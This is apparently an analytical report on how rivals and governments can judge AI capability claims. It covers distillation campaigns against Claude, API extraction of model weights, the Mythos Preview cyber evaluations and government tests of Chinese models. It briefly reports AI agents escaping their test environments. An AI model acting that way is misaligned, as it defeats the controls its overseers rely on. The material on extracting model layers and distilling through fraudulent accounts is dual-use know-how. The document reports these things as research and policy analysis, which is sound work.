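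More information doesn't always help firms stop, though. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, considers firms that suspect their rival might never stop. Faster detection can at first make such firms less willing to stop, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, both can stop safely.

### Outputs that a rival can train on

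An API gives rivals the model's answers as well as evidence of its ability. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and a rival can do the same with any model it can query.

In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere showed how little data this can take. They fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. The original Qwen solved eight of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. The new model, s1, solved 17, more than OpenAI's o1-preview.

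Most of the ability was probably in Qwen already, since Alibaba had spent far more on training it. s1 also used a trick that made it think for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen scored 49% and s1 scored 60%, still well behind o1-preview's 73%. Cheap distillation can improve how a strong model uses what it knows, but here it didn't copy everything the leading model could do.

Companies reported distillation on a much larger scale in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

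By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic's latest *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026):

| Lab | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
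| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a similar campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

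Some of Anthropic's accusations are also relevant to how much outsiders can learn from an API. Anthropic says that in ten days Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its model, Kimi. If this is true, some people who thought they were testing Kimi were testing Claude. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of a similar practice with some users of outside coding tools.

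### How much distillation helped

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

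American companies also seem to train on the outputs of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines wouldn't have needed fraudulent accounts.

The accusers haven't published evidence that would let outsiders settle the matter. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, but no independent party has published server logs or training data, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. No court has examined the claims. A Chinese specialist told Caixin, in *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), that US companies lobby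 instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation explains much of the progress others cite as proof that the limits don't work.

Even if every account was real, outsiders would still have to work out how much the answers helped. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that this is difficult to measure. The number of exchanges is a poor guide. Assuming, for illustration, an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would amount to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 2% of that total. Yet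 s1 improved greatly after training on just 1,000 examples, so a small amount of well-chosen data can matter.

Anthropic's new defences may offer a better test. The company says early evidence suggests the defences cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models now stop gaining on American ones, distillation probably mattered a great deal. However, IBTimes UK relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to GPT-6 Astra. If they did, this test won't show much about how important distillation was.

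The US agencies also say that distillation gave Chinese companies shorter timelines and lower costs. That could be true even if DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3's training run is accurate. Training on answers from another company's model wouldn't change the number of chip-hours in the run, but it would make the low cost weaker evidence of DeepSeek's own skill.

### The weights

An API can also leak some of a model's weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a basic feature of its design, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run it, so OpenAI lost far less than it could through distillation.

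An open-weight release gives away the whole model, so a rival can train on as many of the model's answers as it likes without the developer noticing. The rival still doesn't get the failed experiments from which the developer learned what works.

How much time this saves a rival depends on how far behind it was. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and leading American models since 2023 at about seven months. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three or four months. These estimates measure different gaps, and both probably understate the lead because they exclude unreleased models. Still, they suggest that a leader publishing its best weights would save its closest followers months rather than years.

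A company seven months behind the leaders teaches them much less by publishing its weights. That may be one reason Mistral and DeepSeek publish theirs, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. A trailing company that publishes its weights still helps competitors at its own level and loses some sales to companies that host its model.

### Evidence that reassures a rival and exposes the discloser

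Governments face a version of this problem when they negotiate over weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring detailed enough to assure a state that its rival is complying can also expose the rival to attack. They argue that this is why states seldom agree to limit their arms, even though a deal would save both sides money. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

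A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is detailed enough for one side and safe enough for the other. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns where it is and how it is protected. An inspector who reads training logs may learn how to build the model.

Negotiators can sometimes limit how much detail a disclosure reveals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed planes over one another's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verifying claims about AI is among the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on.

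A state that reveals a secret military capability may deter its enemies, but it also gives them a chance to prepare. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that whether to reveal a capability depends on whether the state has others that could do the same job, and on how well the enemy could respond. A state should be most reluctant to reveal a capability that it can't replace and that its enemy could easily counter.

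By this reasoning, a government that has used AI to find one flaw in an enemy's network should not disclose it, because the enemy could then fix it. Revealing that its AI can find such flaws in most software would give away less, because the enemy can't fix them all quickly. Publishing a proof in pure mathematics would give away even less, because the proof is evidence of the AI's ability but gives the enemy nothing to fix.

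### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants a rival to believe a claim about its unreleased model. Each month of lead over that rival is worth 100 to the developer. The rival initially gives the claim a 0.3 probability of being true.

| Evidence | Cost to the developer | Equivalent loss of lead | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0.3 |
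| Outside test | 20 | Six days | 0.8 |
| API | 150 | A month and a half | 0.95 |
| Weights | 600 | Six months | 1 |

Let V be the developer's gain when a rival goes from fully disbelieving the claim to fully believing it, and suppose that the gain from a smaller change in belief is proportional. An outside test raises the rival's belief by 0.5, so the developer's net gain is 0.5V − 20. The net gain is 0.65V − 150 for the API and 0.7V − 600 for the weights.

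The API beats the outside test if 0.15V is more than the extra cost of 130, so V has to be more than about 870. The weights beat the API only if 0.05V is more than 450, so V has to be more than 9,000. The developer's best choice is therefore:

- no evidence if V is below 40
- an outside test if V is between 40 and about 870
- an API if V is between about 870 and 9,000
- the weights if V is above 9,000.

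A V of 9,000 is worth seven and a half years of lead, so this developer would hardly ever publish its weights just to be believed. A trailing company might find it worthwhile. If publishing its weights gave away only 200, that would be a better choice than the API once V passed 1,000.

The choice between a test and an API depends heavily on how much the rival trusts the evaluator. If the rival is only 70% sure that the evaluator is good, a certificate raises its belief to about 0.59, as calculated earlier, instead of 0.8. The API is then better than the test when V exceeds about 360. A developer that could find an evaluator its rival trusts might therefore avoid opening an API.

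Better defences against distillation would also favour the API. Suppose 120 of the API's cost of 150 comes from distillation, and defences cut that part by 90%. The API's cost then falls to 42, and it is a better choice than the test once V exceeds about 150. The saving would be smaller if a few well-chosen answers cause most of the damage, as the s1 result suggests they might.

The assumption that partial belief is worth a proportional share may be wrong. A rival might change its plans only if its belief is at least 0.9. In that case, an outside test that raises its belief to 0.8 costs the developer 20 and gains nothing. The API is the best choice whenever V is more than 150, and the weights are never worth their extra cost, because the API is already enough to change the rival's plans.

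## Judging claims about a model that outsiders cannot use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at breaking into software to put on general sale. Outsiders couldn't download it or buy access, and at first almost all the evidence came from Anthropic. By June, however, they could judge parts of the claim with fair confidence. To do this, outsiders can split the claim into parts, find out who has tested which version of the model, look for effects the ability would have had in the world, and check whether something else could have caused them.

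### What Anthropic claimed

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

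Sceptics complained that nobody outside this circle could check the claim, and that a company preparing to sell shares had a motive to exaggerate. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". A company that withholds a model loses sales, which makes its warning more believable. But it loses little if the model is too expensive to sell widely or isn't ready, and outsiders couldn't rule out either.

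The announcement combined several claims, and some were much easier to check than others.

| Part of the claim | Who could check it in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds serious, previously unknown flaws | Anyone, for flaws that maintainers had already fixed |
| It can turn a flaw into a working attack | Partners and government testers |
| It does both much better than earlier models | Anyone with access to Mythos Preview and an older model |
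| It needs almost no human guidance | Partners, on their own software |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Each program's maintainers, for their own program |

Anthropic described three cases that maintainers had fixed: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg; and several flaws in Linux. Anyone can inspect the fixes and confirm that the flaws were real. But the fixes don't show how much help the model had, or whether an older model could have found the same flaws. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published hashes, as it later did in its public ledger.

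Critics also objected to how people repeated one test result. Anthropic had its models try to exploit flaws in a copy of the Firefox browser that lacked some of its usual defences. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 4.4%. That was probably still an improvement, but someone who heard only "72%" would expect the model to break into an up-to-date browser most of the time.

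### Who had tested which version

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could test the model, and soon after the announcement it published results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

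AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%.

Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts and never finished. If the two models were equally able, Mythos Preview would still get all three successes by chance about one time in ten, so being "the first model to finish" is weaker evidence of a large improvement than it sounds. Average progress is more informative because it uses every attempt. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

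AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The results may understate the model's ability, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when performance was still rising. That many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the price Anthropic set for participants once their free use ran out.

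AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. The earlier checkpoint had failed to complete Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier checkpoint.

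According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the earlier checkpoint was an internal one about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had the stronger April version. This explains much of the argument about whether the model was special, because people who said that GPT-5.5 had caught up were often comparing it with the earlier checkpoint.

AISI's ten attempts per model can't establish how much better the April version was. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished The Last Ones nine times between them, one would beat the other by three or more about 37% of the time. To get a firmer answer, Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, into a single index of cyber ability. By this index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have produced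 a model this good around November. The 90% interval was 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

Epoch mostly collected other people's scores, some from AISI and public leaderboards and others from the companies' own reports. Much of the jump comes from four tests, one of which is Anthropic's own. For that test, Epoch entered a score of 100% because Anthropic had said that the model exploited every flaw it was given. But AISI's simulated attacks are also among the four, and they support the same conclusion. Anthropic's researchers had called the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" and a main reason for restricting it (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*), and their claim about that ability held up well.

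### Traces in the world

Epoch found no test of discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart, so the evidence for this half of the claim has to come from the flaws people actually found.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and it invited about 150 more organisations to join. Epoch looked for evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's count. It compared the number of serious flaws in the public records of 21 large organisations with the 2025 average. The number was 142% higher in April and 262% higher in May.

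Epoch also collected reports from the partners:

- Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though it didn't find any new kind of flaw.
- Cloudflare said it raised few false alarms and could show which minor flaws became serious in combination.
- Amazon's cloud division called it better than earlier models and said it had found room for improvement even in some of Amazon's best-tested software.
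- Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

These organisations used the model on their own software, so they were in a good position to judge it. But Anthropic chose them and gave them free use, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. Palo Alto Networks' report covered several models, including OpenAI's, so it is better evidence that AI had become good at this work than that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models.

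### Was it the model or the money?

The number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look as well as on how good their tools are. If the number of flaws found rose in proportion to spending, the 21 organisations could have found four times as many in May with the old models by quadrupling their spending on the search. That is more than the increase Epoch saw. In practice, extra searching usually finds fewer new flaws as the easy ones run out, so the increase is still some evidence of better tools. But outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is without knowing what the organisations spent.

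At Anthropic's price for participants, $100 million would pay for the model to read four trillion tokens. Curl's source code has about 660,000 words, or perhaps two million tokens, so that would be enough to read all of it two million times. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that some of these discoveries didn't need a new model, although AISLE sells a competing service and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

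Curl offers a partial way around the problem, because earlier AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for real vulnerabilities. If Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws, it should have found many that the other tools had missed.

Stenberg was promised access but never got it. Somebody who had access ran the scan and sent him a report on 6 May, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and rated it low severity. Three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools did, and concluded that the hype was mainly marketing. He said he could speak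 only for curl.

The result is evidence against a huge leap in finding flaws, but the scan was far from complete. By late May, halfway to curl's next release, the maintainers had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for it, only one of which came from the Mythos scan (*curl up 2026 summary*). In October they prepared fixes for 22 more, including the first of high severity in three years (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg doesn't say which tools found them. Programmers may have introduced some of them after May, but probably not all. The same model might have found more in May with a different harness or a longer search, so one person's single scan is weak evidence of the most the model could do.

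In November curl had a second experience with Anthropic's tools. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. He doesn't know for certain which model it uses. The maintainers sorted them as follows:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
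| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Something needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), as Anthropic had claimed, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. A reader who took the 94.2% confirmation rate in Anthropic's ledger as the share of findings that attackers could use would probably overestimate that share severalfold, at least for well-maintained software. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

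Epoch judged that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. That advantage may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. This verdict seems right, given the public evidence. It means that the thousands of flaws, the most widely repeated part of the announcement, were the weakest evidence of a large advance.

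A fairly cheap experiment could settle the question about finding flaws. A tester could give Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same 50 programs, the same harness and the same budget per program, and have maintainers judge the findings without knowing which model made them. If Opus found nearly as many flaws, most of the increase in April and May came from spending.

### When the company measures its own research

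AI companies also make claims about how much of their own research AI now does. These are harder to check than claims about cyber ability, because the evidence consists of internal projects. Two such claims appeared in September 2026, in an Anthropic post on how it measures the pace of AI development and in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | The company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" |
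| Definition | Claude leads the work while people supervise it | A system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Who measured it | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | OpenAI |

Splitting these claims requires asking what the company counted. A figure of 26% could be a share of tasks, hours or computing power, and these shares could differ widely if Claude mostly leads short jobs. Deciding who "leads" also takes judgment. If a researcher suggests an idea, Claude designs and runs the experiment, and the researcher rejects the first result and asks for another, reasonable people could disagree about who led.

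The share of code a model writes also doesn't translate directly into speed. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of its new code, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the time people need to review the code has become the bottleneck. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time on a project. Even if Claude wrote all of it instantly, the project would still take 60% as long as before, which is only about 1.7 times as fast.

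Small errors by the rater could change the 26% figure considerably. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the work that Claude led but wrongly credits Claude with leading 10% of the rest. If Claude really led 20% of the work, the rater would report

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

If the rater wrongly credited Claude with 20% of the rest, the true share would be below 9%. But a constant error can't explain the growth, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 10% of other people's work would have reported at least 10% in February, when Anthropic reported under 1%. For error to explain the growth, it would have had to increase, for example because Anthropic changed the rating model or its staff began to record their work differently. So the rise is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

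The most obvious sign of automated research would be faster progress, but the evidence on whether progress has sped up conflicts. The think tank IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a steeper trend with the Mythos models, while Epoch's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August. Anthropic uses an internal version of Epoch's index, and it revised the Mythos Preview system card so that readers wouldn't confuse the two (Anthropic). In October METR, whose staff had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

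These findings could all be right. Epoch can only score models that outsiders have been able to test, and research that Claude led in August may not affect a public model for months. METR's estimate also concerns one company, while Epoch's trend follows the best models from any company. Still, Epoch's result gives a rival reason to doubt that AI had already made research several times faster by the first half of 2026, because the public index would probably have shown it.

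A speed-up could also have other causes. The companies have been spending more on computing power, and a lab that doubles its chips can run more experiments even if AI does none of the research. IFP also cites direct tests of Claude. In one, Anthropic's models had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. This test separates the effect of the model from the effect of extra staff, though not necessarily from the effect of extra computing power. But it involved two people and one problem, and Anthropic ran it.

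OpenAI's claim has a different weakness. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If agents had succeeded on 70% of such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 35% without help. A task that takes a researcher a few days leaves even more chances for something to go wrong.

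OpenAI's claim can still be true, because its definition includes human direction, as an intern's job normally does. But direction could mean a paragraph of instructions at the start or a correction every hour, and hourly corrections would save a researcher much less time. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, so the claim is much narrower than its later goal of a fully automated researcher. A rival should read it as evidence that OpenAI's agents do useful research work with help, and look for the success rate and the hours of help before concluding more.

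The evaluators already embedded at Anthropic could check the 26% figure by drawing 200 pieces of August's research at random, reading the logs, and having two people rate each piece separately by a published rule. The margin of error on a share of 26% would be about six points, and how often the two raters disagreed would show how vague "leads" is. To test whether the work went faster, Anthropic could randomly assign some projects to teams that use an older Claude model, give every team the same computing power, and compare how long the projects take.

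For OpenAI's intern, outside researchers could write 50 tasks that each take a skilled person two or three days and give them to both the agent and human researchers. Judges would grade the results without knowing which came from the agent, and the evaluators would record every human intervention. With 50 tasks, the margin of error would be up to 14 percentage points. That is narrow enough to distinguish an agent that finishes 70% of such tasks alone from one that finishes 30%, but too wide to show whether this month's model is slightly better than last month's.

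## What governments and rival developers act on

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, its own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models roughly two months old. CAISI, the US government's testing body, ran the weights on hardware it controlled and concluded that V4-Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

### Government tests of Chinese models

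CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, which it chose before seeing any results. Two of them were not public. One was the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier series of ARC Prize puzzles. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built itself and in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
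| Five public science and mathematics tests, averaged | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles (public) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 Semi-Private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the public science and mathematics tests but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the held-out ones. Contamination could explain this, but so could the low difficulty of the public tests, which barely separate these models. V4-Pro was also far behind on the public hacking puzzles, so memorised answers probably aren't the full explanation.

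The choice of test also helps explain why the two countries describe the gap so differently. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure covers later models than CAISI's table does and may use another measure. But a reader could also get a gap of about 3 points from CAISI's table by comparing V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 on the first row alone.

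CAISI combined all the results in much the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI has also checked individual claims by developers. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, said that its GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding tests and that its ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the first claim was probably right but doubted the second, because GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

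These reports are coming out faster. CAISI published its test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release in November 2025. The report on GLM-5.2 took 22 days. For Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI needed a week, and published before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attack-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But the testers had to base K3's overall cyber score on that one benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than other models'.

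The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). At the pace of the K3 test, less than half the work would be done by then.

Britain's estimate of the gap covers only cyber tasks. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated network attack they had used on Mythos Preview.

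The range fits GLM-5.2 well. On the short tasks it matched models released four months earlier, and on the long attack it got as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. The range fits V4-Pro less well. V4-Pro matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been among the best at cyber tasks even when new. UK AISI also warned that it hadn't tried hard to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

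### Can a rival's government be a fair tester?

Chinese readers have good reason to be suspicious of CAISI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. When it published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In an introduction to a translation of the think tank's report, published on Huxiu, a Chinese editor argued that warnings from American security research in general serve to lobby for the suppression of China.

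The tests look fairer than Lutnick's statement. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty set-up. It ran the mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. It has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2026 it found V4-Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had reported that a comparable American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best. UK AISI, using its own short tasks, found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, the same American model CAISI had matched it to.

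That agreement wouldn't reassure everyone, since Britain is a close American ally and the two institutes work together. Both also tested American models with some safeguards switched off, while Chinese models kept theirs. This probably made little difference, because the Chinese models rarely refused the cyber tasks. A bigger problem is that much of the evidence that V4-Pro lags comes from held-out tests that nobody in China can inspect, so a Chinese official has to take CAISI's word for the most important part of the result.

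Foreigners can learn even less from China's published tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for safety in 2025. CAICT made most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### The EU's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of models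 on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some recipients were Chinese.

If a company's answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or order its recall.

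None of the questions reported so far is about whether a benchmark score is true. The law does cover capability claims indirectly, because a developer must tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. A developer can also be fined for giving a false answer to a formal request. A capability claim in such an answer therefore deserves more trust than the same claim in a launch post, for the same reason that a claim in a share prospectus does.

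The Commission's information is still incomplete. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

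### Official reactions to Mythos Preview

Britain had its own test results soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and later official steps relied on them. On 4 June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI, and that a senior UK AISI official thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. On 12 June the science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a "step-change" and cited UK AISI's results. But in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) they added that tests in artificial environments have limits, and described a programme to try frontier models in the government's own cyber defence.

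US officials could check Anthropic's claim directly, because CAISI had a version of Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards disabled. The scores appeared in July in the report on GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support the view that Mythos Preview's advantage was in writing attacks.

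Chinese officials are not publicly known to have had comparable access, and Anthropic doesn't sell its models in China. They would have had to judge Mythos Preview from published tests, the flaws maintainers had fixed, and whatever their intelligence services could find out.

### What rival developers respond to

Companies rarely explain why they changed a price or a release date, so the timing is often the only clue to the reason. Timing can mislead, as these well-known cases show.

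| Competitor's move | Rival's response | Delay | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek offered V2 through its API at very low prices, 6 May 2024 | Alibaba cut one model's price by 97%, and Baidu made two models free | 15 days | ByteDance had launched its own cheap models six days before |
| DeepSeek released R1's weights, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI launched o3-mini | 11 days | Sam Altman had said on 17 January that it was a couple of weeks away |
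| The same release | OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019 | Six and a half months | Other open models were also gaining users |
| Google launched Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI declared a "code red" and then launched GPT-5.2 | 13 days, then 10 more | An OpenAI executive said GPT-5.2 had been in the works for many months |

The launch of o3-mini is probably the weakest evidence that OpenAI reacted to R1, although it looks like the quickest reaction. Altman said after R1 came out that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but he had already given a date for o3-mini. R1's influence is easier to see in the open-weight release, which took much longer. On 31 January 2025, answering questions on Reddit, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a new strategy.

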